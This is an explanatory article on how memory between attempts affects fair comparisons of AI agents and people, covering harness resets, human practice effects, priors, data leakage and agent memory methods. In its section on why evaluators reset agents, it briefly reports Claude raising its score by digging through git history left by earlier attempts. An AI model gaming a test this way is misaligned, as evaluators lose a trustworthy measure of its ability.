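# Comparing AI agents and people fairly on long tasks that need memory between attempts

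## Episodes, resets and memory

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as running a command, clicking a button or making a move in a game, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained largely to continue text. Developers and researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and often compare the agents' scores with those of people who did the same tasks.

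Comparing agents and people fairly is harder when a task takes practice. A person who loses a game and starts again knows roughly what went wrong the first time. An agent that starts again may have no trace of its first attempt, because the software around the model deleted the record or never made one. Their scores can then differ for a reason that has little to do with ability, so readers need to know what the agent keeps between attempts and for how long.

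### How an agent works

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. The software that lets it act is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, includes among the harness's parts the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the isolated workspace where tools run, and the layer that reads and writes memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together.

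Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is the text the model will read. It holds standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, for instance to add a diagram to a project's documentation.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates new text. This may begin with private reasoning. It ends either in an answer for the user or in a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder.
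3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another action.

In a game, the observation is a description or picture of the board and the action is a move, but the cycle is the same.

The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed throughout an ordinary test. So at step 50 the model can use the result of step 3 only if that result, or a note of it, is still in the prompt. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as independent and stateless unless the developer passes the earlier messages back in. Codex does this by sending the conversation again with every request.

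The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can read and write in total in a single request. When the prompt nears this limit, the harness has to drop old text, summarise it or store it somewhere else.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, consider three places where experience could survive from one attempt to the next. The model's weights last, but changing them takes further training. Its internal working state typically disappears at the end of a request. That leaves storage outside the model, and without some way to record experience and use it again, Huang and colleagues write, "every episode leaves the agent unchanged." If the harness saves nothing and opens an empty context window for each attempt, the agent starts the hundredth attempt with the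 same knowledge as the first.

An agent can save information for later tasks unintentionally. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a small script to fetch a user's contacts ten at a time and stop at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home folder, and the agent reused it on later tasks, along with its hidden limit. An evaluator who clears only the conversation leaves the memory held in such files in place.

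### Where memory can end

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined starting state to an end such as a win, a loss or a time limit. Chen and colleagues use "episode" in this sense, while Anthropic calls it a trial. A run is a series of episodes by one learner, whose memory may persist from one episode to the next. Separate runs share nothing. Someone who plays a game twenty times completes one run of twenty episodes, while twenty strangers who play it once each complete twenty runs.

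Between episodes, the environment (the board, the website, the folder of code) returns to its starting state, for human players as well as agents. The harness may also delete the information the agent has gathered. Many papers call both of these a "reset", but only the deletion puts an agent at a disadvantage that a person does not share. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. After a failed attempt, all its agents return to the benchmark's starting point, but some carry over text about the failure and others carry over nothing.

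A harness can cut memory at any of four boundaries:

- After each action. In the strictest version the model receives the current observation and no history at all. A milder version removes only the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide gives an example of a conversation in which the visible text carries over from step to step while the private reasoning does not, so the model can see what it did earlier but not why. Some models now have a setting that keeps the earlier reasoning available.
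- After each level. Some games consist of levels that build on the same rules, among them the games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. An agent cut at this point can use its discoveries until the level ends, and then has to make them again.
- After each episode. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how agents learn unfamiliar games, the condition named NAIVE works this way: the agent has the full dialogue of the current episode, and the harness discards it before the next.
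- After each run. The MEMORY condition of the same benchmark adds the complete histories of earlier episodes to each new prompt, and drops the oldest only when they no longer fit. Bai and colleagues likewise let memory build up over as many as six attempts at one case and clear it before the next case.

A report that an agent "had memory" is incomplete unless it specifies which resets the memory survives. An agent in the NAIVE condition remembers a great deal during a long game but carries nothing it learned into the next one.

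### A lock with ten codes

Suppose a lock has ten possible codes, all equally likely, and the correct one never changes. Each episode allows one guess.

One learner remembers the codes that failed and never repeats them. The correct code is equally likely to come up on any guess from the first to the tenth, so the learner always succeeds within ten guesses and needs (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5 on average.

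The other learner loses its memory after every episode, so it can do no better than pick one of the ten codes at random each time, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. On average it needs 10 guesses. The chance that ten guesses in a row all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Guesses so far | Lock open, with memory | Lock open, reset after each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% |
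| 5 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% |

The two learners reason equally well, since each makes the best guess that its information allows. They are equally likely to succeed on the first guess, and the whole difference in the later rows comes from memory. The right-hand column also rises, but only because that learner gets more chances. Its twentieth guess is exactly as likely to succeed as its first.

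Random guessing is a generous assumption for the learner without memory. If it tried the same code every time, it would open the lock on the first attempt in one case out of ten and otherwise never. A language model's output varies between attempts, but not necessarily evenly across the possibilities.

When the reset happens also matters. Suppose each episode allows three guesses instead of one. A learner that remembers throughout the run needs 2.2 episodes on average. If its memory is reset after each episode, it avoids repeating guesses within an episode but not between episodes, and the average rises to 3.3. Resetting after every guess raises it to 3.7. Most of the increase here comes from forgetting between episodes rather than within them, but a task with hundreds of actions per episode could easily reverse that.

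In one respect, the lock makes memory look more useful than it is in real tasks. Each failed code rules out exactly one possibility, so a list of failed codes cannot be misleading. Failures in real tasks are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that notes on earlier failures raised agents' success on web tasks in some settings and lowered it in others, compared with retrying without notes. An incomplete account of what went wrong can commit an agent to the wrong approach on its next attempt.

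### Two questions that one score can confuse

Suppose a person opens the lock on the sixth try and an agent has still not opened it after ten. Whether this is evidence about the agent's ability to learn depends on what the test was meant to measure. It might be meant to measure how well the model learns when it can remember, or how well the system performs as deployed, with whatever memory its users get.

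The first question requires memory to be on. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) call a system stateless if its response depends only on the current problem. Such a system cannot improve from one problem to the next "by construction," so a flat score from it reflects the set-up. To measure learning, they give the same system the same problem with and without its accumulated experience. They define gain as the score with that experience minus the score without it.

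One of the benchmark's tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. A system that has worked out these conventions can answer later questions with fewer queries. A model that is merely good at databases scores well both with and without experience, so subtracting one score from the other removes that advantage. Across the six subject areas, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, achieved about a quarter of the improvement it could have made.

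For the second question, the right memory setting is the one the product uses. Many products keep a history. Coding assistants work through many tasks in one session, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists memory among the features that customers can already try. Froger and colleagues tested how keeping a history affects performance on ordinary benchmark tasks. They gave agents the same tasks in fresh sessions and then in long persistent ones, with up to 40 software problems in a row.

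In fresh sessions, three models solved between 50.4% and 53.8% of the software problems. In persistent sessions, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 stayed within two percentage points of their fresh-session scores, averaged over the software problems and two sets of personal-assistant tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro dropped 5.9 points. Someone choosing a model for long sessions would have missed this difference by looking only at the fresh-session results. The reset made DeepSeek v4 Pro look better than it is in use, the opposite of what happens with the lock.

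A model may learn quickly when it can see its history, but be used in a product that deletes that history after every attempt. Testing it without memory then describes the product correctly but doesn't measure the model's capacity to learn. The result is misleading if an evaluator compares that score with the scores of people who remembered every attempt and presents the gap as a difference in learning.

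### Why evaluators reset agents

Most evaluations wipe the agent's memory between tasks, for good reasons that have nothing to do with handicapping the agent.

The most important reason to reset between attempts is statistical independence. Model output varies, so evaluators repeat each task and average the results, usually assuming that the attempts do not affect each other. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding on all three attempts. That calculation is invalid if the second attempt can draw on the first. Anthropic therefore recommends a clean environment for every attempt, and warns that leftover files or exhausted computing resources can make several attempts fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent.

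Resets also make results easier to reproduce. An evaluator can repeat a single task later, or run hundreds side by side, because no result depends on what came before. Without resets, the order of the tasks matters. Asawa and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging each system over five passes, in which the order may differ. Running without resets also provides less independent evidence. The 420 software problems of Froger and colleagues form only 11 sequences, one for each code repository, and they calculate their margins of error from whole sequences because tasks within a sequence influence one another.

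Another problem is leakage, where one attempt reveals the answer to another. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the git history (the log of changes to the code) left by earlier attempts. This raised the score, but the score then partly measured the ability to find old work. Even Froger and colleagues, who want experience to carry over, clean the git history before each software task and cut off internet access.

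None of these precautions work for people. An evaluator who wants a second human attempt unaffected by the first has to recruit someone new, whose prior experience will be different.

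## What people and agents carry from one attempt to the next

People usually do better the second time they take a test, even one designed to measure a stable ability. Psychologists call this a retest effect or practice effect. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of repeated cognitive tests, with 134,436 participants. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size takes someone from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it.

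When people retake cognitive ability tests, their scores soon stop rising, but their speed improves for longer. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) covered 122 studies and found no further gains in scores after the third test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) found that response times fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation between the first test and the second, and by almost half a standard deviation by the fourth, with no sign of levelling off. Results varied widely between studies, though, and few studies went beyond two tests.

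Cognitive tests typically consist of many short questions, but in a game with one hidden rule, the first attempt might reveal the rule and make the second far easier. The average gain from retaking a cognitive test may therefore be a poor guide to the gain from replaying a game.

When people score higher on a retest, part of the gain comes from remembering the test itself. Hausknecht and colleagues found larger gains when people took an identical test again than when they took a different version of it. Other likely causes are better strategies, less anxiety and greater familiarity with the format. People can also become quicker at operating a test without getting better at answering it. In *Quantification of practice effects in a self-administered online cognitive pre-screening test*, cognitively normal people who repeated an online test on the same day were up to a minute faster, but the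 number of items they got right barely changed.

An agent gets these benefits only if it keeps its history. It may have less to learn about the controls than a person, since its prompt usually lists the available actions. Scoring by time therefore penalises a human beginner for struggling with the interface, whereas scoring by the number of moves penalises only the wrong moves.

### Forgetting

People lose much of what they learn, and how fast depends on the material. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1880 experiment. Dros, the only subject, memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables and relearned them later. A row took him about 31 repetitions at first. Relearning it took 16 repetitions after 20 minutes, 21 after a day and 28 after a month. After a month, his earlier effort saved him only 4% of the work, compared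 with 21% for Ebbinghaus, the original subject.

People retain practical skills longer than memorised nonsense syllables. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their initial gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Gains from taking a cognitive test can last even longer. Salthouse and Tucker-Drob (2008), in *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change*, cite studies that detected them five and twelve years later.

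An agent loses information differently from a person. While text stays in the prompt, the model receives it exactly, whether it is one step old or a thousand. When the harness deletes the text, the model loses all of it at once. Exact access to earlier text helps an agent with a long history in its prompt on tasks full of arbitrary detail, such as the database with obscure table names in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues. A person would have to memorise the names or take notes, and many human tests don't allow notes.

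Having the exact text doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. In Froger and colleagues' study, DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse in long sessions than in fresh ones, although it had more information. Forgetting may sometimes help a person by removing details that no longer matter, but an agent that keeps everything has to pick out the useful parts again at every step.

### Breaks, sleep and fatigue

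Performing better after a break doesn't always mean that a person learned something during it. Das, Karagiorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, studied people who typed a five-key sequence as fast as they could. People typed faster after a ten-second rest than just before it, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of very rapid learning during rest.

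Das and colleagues gave two groups the same amount of practice at keypress sequences, one with breaks and one without. The group with breaks did better during training, but the two groups did equally well on tests afterwards, both in a laboratory experiment with 85 people and in an online one with 358. Performance also jumped after a rest when the sequences never repeated, which left no sequence to learn. Das and colleagues attribute the jump to recovery from fatigue and to planning the first few keypresses in advance. An evaluator who compares a tired player's last game before a break with the first game after it could mistake recovery for learning, as the earlier researchers did.

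Longer breaks seem to help somewhat. Vardal, Bonometti and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, analysed 162,417 players of the online team game *League of Legends*. Players who crowded their games into a short period reached a lower level than those who spread them out. The players chose their own schedules, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The paper also describes a study of about 850,000 players of *Axon*, a simple clicking game. Those who spread their first ten games over more than a day scored higher on the next five, but only by 0.11 standard deviations. A follow-up found no additional benefit when the break included sleep.

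The evidence on sleep is mixed. Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, report that a night's sleep tripled the share of people who discovered a hidden shortcut in a number task, from about 20%. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* reports that even a brief spell of light sleep markedly helped people find such a rule. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* found no such benefit on other kinds of puzzle.

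Losing sleep appears to harm memory. Newbury, Crowley and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, combined studies in which people missed at least one full night's sleep. Memory was worse by about 0.6 standard deviations when the lost night came before learning and by about 0.3 when it came after. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller.

An agent paused overnight resumes with the same weights and stored text, unless its harness reorganises its notes in the meantime. People tested over several days may therefore change between sessions in ways that a paused agent does not.

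Tiredness and boredom make people perform worse in a long session. As his experiment went on, the time Dros took to learn a new list rose by an average of 2.67 seconds per day. Over 75 days, this added more than three minutes to a task that took about half an hour. Murre and Dros suggest that fatigue or interference from earlier lists caused the increase. People can also put in less effort, as the human players in *Learn2Play Bench* did. A model doesn't tire in a comparable way, though its performance may suffer as its prompt grows. A person's learning curve could therefore be flat because they have stopped trying as hard, even though they are still learning.

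### What people already know about a new game

People who have never seen a particular game still expect keys to open doors, spikes to be dangerous, and platforms that look alike to behave alike. Psychologists and AI researchers call such expectations priors.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much priors matter. They built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed its appearance so that particular expectations no longer helped, but kept the layout, the goal and the shortest route the same.

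The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version and told them only to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without explaining the goal. Each person could complete only one version, so nobody started with knowledge of the layout from another version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of keypresses | 3.6 | 6 |
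| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as ice cream that kills | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The most useful expectation seems to have been the very general one that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating. Players who could see distinct blocks but not what they represented finished in 4.3 minutes, compared with 7.7 minutes when decoys covered the platforms.

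Knowledge of the controls and of gravity also mattered. Reversing the arrow keys and turning the whole game on its side each raised the average time to nearly three minutes.

Each death sent the character back to the start, but the player kept what they had learned. Here, each life was an episode and each person's whole game was a run. Memory between episodes mattered more as the priors disappeared, and many people who played the hardest version said they could solve it only by memorising it.

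So many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. This makes the 20-minute average less certain than the others. If it leaves out the people who quit, it probably understates how hard the game was.

Dubey and colleagues also checked whether the altered games were simply harder to see. They tested an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for finishing. The full game was too difficult for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys and disguising empty space made no significant difference to this agent. Only removing the visual similarity between platforms slowed it, nearly doubling the number of actions it needed. The researchers think this is because the design of its type of neural network relies on visual similarity.

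In an earlier comparison on a similar small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so the human advantage fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. Prior knowledge therefore accounted for some of the gap, but a large gap remained. The new textures made only some of the players' prior knowledge unusable, and a more thorough disguise might have narrowed the gap further.

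Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### What a model already knows from training

Unlike the 2018 agent, an agent built on a language model starts with some knowledge of the world. Its training text probably includes many descriptions of games, so, like a human player, it may expect a key to open a door. Results from older agents that learned from scratch are therefore a poor guide to current ones.

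A model's training data may also have included the specific game's rules, a walkthrough or its source code, in which case its "first" attempt resembles that of a person who has read the solution. Resetting the agent doesn't remove this information, because it is stored in the weights. An evaluator can ask people whether they have seen a game before, but a model's answers about its training data may be inaccurate.

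The usual defence is to keep the test tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this approach for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks built around unfamiliar puzzles. The organisers report leading scores only on unpublished tasks. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no prior training.

Developers can't train a model on the secret puzzles, but they can train it on the published tasks or on thousands of imitations. The human testers had no such preparation, although they had a lifetime of experience with shapes, patterns and puzzles. It's hard to say how much each side gains from its background, because nobody can remove a person's background, and removing an agent's would require training a new model.

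### Traces that survive a reset

Information can survive a reset in leftover files and also on the model provider's servers, which the evaluator does not control.

To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the tasks to its provider. The provider may store them, and stored tasks could later end up in training data. This wouldn't affect another run of the same model, whose weights are fixed, but a later model might start with knowledge of a test that was meant to be secret.

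The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, treats retention of test data as a serious risk. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, requires every provider to agree not to retain the data, and describes working with providers to prevent "unintended data persistence." The foundation calls these tasks "semi-private" because some leakage is still possible. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, and doesn't give models web search, which could leak the tasks.

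The foundation looks for signs of leakage by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models have had more opportunity to train on the public tasks, so if the gap in scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This is only a rough signal because the two sets can differ in difficulty. The public tasks are easier in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3.

These agreements can determine which models get tested. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the model came with a data-retention requirement. The foundation offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

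### A person is a newcomer only once

An evaluator can start an agent from the same state any number of times, but cannot make a person forget a task. Waiting is rarely practical, because retest effects take between about two and thirteen years to disappear, according to estimates cited by Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*. Using a different version of the test reduces these effects but may not remove them, since people can still reuse their strategies.

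Repeated human attempts come either from different people or from people with experience. Dubey and colleagues used different people, so they recruited another 120 for every change to the game. For the agent, they only had to restart training with a different random seed. They reported the average of five seeds that succeeded, which could make the agent look more reliable than it was.

Results from different people are also harder to interpret than repeated runs of one agent. Suppose ten people each play a game once and six win. Each person may have had a 60% chance of winning, or six may have been certain to win and four certain to lose. One attempt per person can't show which is true, and a second attempt would include the effect of practice. If an agent wins six of ten separate runs, the result estimates that agent's chance of winning as a newcomer, but not how a different model would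 do. Results from ten people do provide some evidence about people in general.

Identical starting states also make it easier to measure the effect of experience on agents than on people. Asawa and colleagues calculate the gain by comparing the same learner with and without a history, but a person can't be in both conditions. Das and colleagues therefore had to compare two groups of people and relied on each being large enough for individual differences to average out.

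Evaluators don't always take advantage of this. Agent runs can be expensive, and each run sent to an outside provider exposes the tasks again. The ARC Prize Foundation limits spending to $10,000 per run and bases its published scores on a single run.

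## How an agent is given memory between attempts

An agent can carry experience from one episode to the next in many ways, and the differences are easiest to see by following one lost game through each.

Suppose a player has to feed a king. In each episode the player picks five dishes from a menu that gives their colours and temperatures, and wins if the king eats at least four. The king refuses anything red, but nobody tells the player this. This example is loosely based on POISONER, a game in *Learn2Play Bench* in which agents work out a king's tastes from what he accepts and rejects.

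In the first episode, the player serves hot tomato soup, cold bread, hot beetroot stew, cold cheese and hot red curry. The king eats only the bread and the cheese, so the player loses. The king may dislike red food or hot food, and the evidence fits both rules equally well. Serving strawberries, which are red but cold, would settle the question.

The table shows what an agent might have at the start of its second episode. The notes are invented, and a good model might write better ones.

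| What the harness keeps | What the second episode starts with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original instructions | The whole first episode |
| Full transcript | Every dish, its description and the king's reaction | Nothing, while it all fits |
| Transcript with rolling truncation | Perhaps only the cheese and the curry | The earlier dishes |
| Compacted transcript | "Ate bread and cheese. Refused soup, stew and curry." | Colours and temperatures |
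| Notes the model chose to keep | "Bread and cheese are safe." | The refused dishes |
| Written reflection | "I lost because I served hot food. Next time I will serve cold dishes." | The colours, and any doubt about the rule |
| Distilled lesson | "Check the temperature before serving." | The dishes that suggested the lesson |
| Extracted workflow | Nothing, because the episode failed | The whole first episode |
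| Rewritten prompt and program | "Never serve hot food", with a list of dishes that worked | Whatever the rewriting model thought unimportant |
| Files and code | Any log or script the model saved | Anything it did not save |
| Updated weights | The original instructions, read by a slightly different model | Any readable record |

### Keeping the text of earlier episodes

The nearest human equivalent of an agent with no memory is a new player for each episode. But new people bring different hunches, whereas the model starts with the same tendencies each time and may repeat the same mistake. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in the text adventure *Detective* that keeps trying to go west where there is no exit. Without a way to learn, it will probably do so in every episode.

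A full transcript lets the model revise an earlier conclusion. Suppose it guesses that the king dislikes hot food, so it serves strawberries in the second episode. When he refuses them, the model can look back, see that all the refused dishes were red, and correct its rule.

A transcript of an earlier attempt resembles a person's memory of an earlier game, but it gives every line the same prominence, while a person tends to remember the moments that mattered. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "behavioral state decay", in which an agent sees a command fail and later tries a nearly identical one, sometimes with the failure still in its context window.

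Their remedy is a second model that monitors the agent. It keeps one list of facts and another of attempts and their outcomes, and at regular intervals it decides whether to send the agent a reminder. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%. Selective reminders also worked better than keeping the notes always visible to the agent. Some of the gain may have come from the ability of the second model, Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 served as both the agent and the second model, the improvement was only 2.4 percentage points.

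Rolling truncation keeps a transcript within its limit by dropping the oldest text, regardless of its importance, so the agent first loses the early experiments that established how the game works. If it ruled out hot food as the cause in episode 2, it may have to do so again in episode 30. People, by contrast, often remember a striking event from long ago after forgetting a dull one from yesterday.

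Compaction replaces old text with a summary. In AgentFold, a web-browsing system that Huang and colleagues describe, the agent drops irrelevant steps and keeps the critical findings. *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) organises compaction around sub-goals, so the agent sees the details of its current sub-goal and summaries of the rest.

After compaction, the summary is the model's only record of the text it replaced, unless the harness has also stored the original. In the king game, a summary that left out colours would leave the model unable to find the right rule from the first episode alone. The model could still use its general knowledge that tomato soup is usually red, but it would have no such knowledge in a game with invented objects.

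### Notes, reflections and lessons

Some harnesses let the model decide what to save. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) describes one called MemGPT, which treats the context window like a computer's working memory. The model requests actions to move facts between the context window and a larger external store, and a later session starts with whatever the model saved in an earlier one.

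The human counterpart is a notebook. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games whose rules players must discover, recommends that human players use pen and paper. Because people also have their own memory, a note such as "not the soup!" can remind them of the whole scene, whereas a model that reads the same note in a later episode gets only those three words.

Reflexion, an early and widely copied method, makes the model write about its failure. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divide the work into three roles:

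1. An actor plays the episode.
2. An evaluator scores it. This can be another model, a test with known answers or a simple rule, such as counting an episode as stuck after 30 actions.
3. A third model reads the transcript, the score and the earlier reflections, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.

The harness adds the reflection to the actor's next prompt. It usually keeps only the last one to three reflections because context windows were small at the time.

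On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer, an agent with reflections solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. The same agent without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, an agent given both reflections and its previous transcript scored 8 percentage points higher than one given only the transcript.

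A person who loses a game may also talk through the mistake, but they still remember the game and can notice later that their explanation was wrong. A Reflexion agent that keeps only its explanation has no record of the attempt to check it against.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores more general lessons, meant for use on other tasks as well. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. After an episode, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts several lessons, including warnings from failures. Before the next task, the harness finds the past experiences most similar to it and puts their lessons in the prompt.

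The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on one set of shopping tasks, yet simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. Across a larger set of web tasks, the lessons raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. A lesson of this kind works like a rule of thumb. People often have some sense of how well a rule of thumb has worked for them, but a stored lesson has no record of how well it has worked unless the harness adds one.

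### Workflows, programs and files

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) saves routines that a model extracts from successful episodes, replacing the specific details with placeholders. For example, buying dry cat food on Amazon yields a routine for finding any product. An agent that has learned to find a place by name on a map site can build on that routine to find the place's postcode. Most of the improvement on the map tasks came within the first 40 or so.

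Only episodes that an evaluator judges successful produce workflows. The lost game with the king therefore adds nothing to memory, although it contained almost enough evidence to find the rule.

Workflows, like habits, repeat what worked before. A person carries out a habit with little thought, and it strengthens with practice, whereas a workflow is text that the model has to read and apply at every step. Some systems store working code instead of text. Voyager, for example, keeps a library of programs it has checked, though a model still decides when to use them.

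In EvoTest, a second model reads the transcript after each episode and rewrites much of the agent. It can change the standing instructions, the record of actions that worked or failed, settings such as how random the model's choices are, and a small program that summarises progress during play. It proposes several new versions, and the harness then picks the version with the highest value of

average score so far + β × √(log N / (1 + n)),

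where N is the number of episodes completed, n is the number of times the agent has used that version, and β controls how strongly to favour untested versions. If a new version does badly, its average falls and the harness can return to the old one.

He and colleagues tested this by having agents replay six text adventures from identical starts. They scored each run by the share of the maximum points it won over all its episodes. On *Detective*, the full system scored 0.94. It scored 0.52 without rewriting the instructions, 0.68 without the formula for choosing versions, and 0.82 without the record of successful and failed actions.

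The closest human counterpart is a player whose coach watches a recording and rewrites the game plan. Part of the agent's improvement can come from the skill of the model that does the rewriting, just as part of a player's can come from the coach's. OpenAI's o3 did the rewriting, while a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the games. When a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did the rewriting, the score on *Detective* fell to 0.68.

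A coding harness leaves more of these choices to the model. OpenCode, which *Learn2Play Bench* uses to compare models, gives the agent a command line and files. In the king game, the agent could save a table of dishes and write a short program to check which rules fit. It can also look up old results or run a calculation in the middle of an episode, whereas the other methods follow preset steps. This is like working at one's own desk, with old papers and tools to hand, except that a person usually remembers that the papers exist. An agent has to find its old files or be instructed to look for them, and it may trust a script whose limits it no longer remembers, as in the case of the contacts script described by Froger and colleagues.

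Weight updates change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to imitate actions from earlier episodes, which helps little when those episodes failed. Reinforcement learning gets very little information from a single game. He and colleagues report that each update took five to ten minutes on four high-end processors, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for EvoTest. When Qwen3-32B was used in every role, EvoTest averaged 0.35 on three games, slightly above reinforcement learning's 0.31.

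Changed weights resemble a practised skill because they let the agent act differently without consulting any record. People usually also keep some memory of the practice, and they can learn a simple fact from one experience. To keep runs separate, an evaluator must also restore the original weights between them.

### Wrong rules and lost evidence

Acting on a wrong rule can keep an agent from finding the evidence against it. If the agent decides that the king dislikes hot food, it will stop serving hot dishes and never discover that he likes porridge. It may even win because the cold dishes it chooses happen not to be red, and take the win as confirmation of its rule.

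In GEMFORGE, a game in *Learn2Play Bench*, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an EvoTest agent added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

Full transcripts preserve the evidence, and in *Learn2Play Bench* they beat the more elaborate memory methods with one of the models tested. But in the text adventures of He and colleagues, agents with full transcripts averaged 0.13, compared with 0.11 for agents with no memory, 0.25 for those with running summaries and 0.32 for those with reflections. He and colleagues used older models and different games, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. To correct a rule, an agent needs the evidence and also has to notice which parts of it matter.

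*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes StepLearn, a system meant to stop an agent from trusting a rule too soon. StepLearn can write a rule after any informative step, along with the conditions for using it and the result it predicts. The agent can use the rule immediately, but only until the episode ends. In later episodes, the system hides the rule from the agent and checks its prediction whenever the agent happens to take a relevant action. In the standard settings, the rule becomes available again after correct predictions in at least two other episodes, if at least 67% of its conclusive tests were correct.

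StepLearn also removes or de-emphasizes rules that later prove unhelpful. Without this safeguard, GPT-5-mini's average success rate on ALFWorld fell from 84.0% to 76.4%. Most of the damage came in the fifth round, when success dropped to 67.9% from 81.3% in the fourth, so a four-round test would not have shown this drop.

### Irrelevant memories and bad examples

When tasks vary, a harness may give the model lessons from the wrong task. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which covered areas including programming, web research and customer service. In one condition, each benchmark had its own memory. In another, the agent worked through the benchmarks in order with a shared memory, and in a third, the tasks were mixed together.

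Memory improved average results only slightly over the same models without it, by 1.37 percentage points with separate memories, 0.75 with the benchmarks in order and 0.90 with mixed tasks. ACE, which writes its experience directly into the prompt, gained an average of 2.28 points with separate memories but lost 1.26 with mixed tasks. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only the entries that look relevant, gained an average of 0.78 points with separate memories and 1.79 with mixed tasks.

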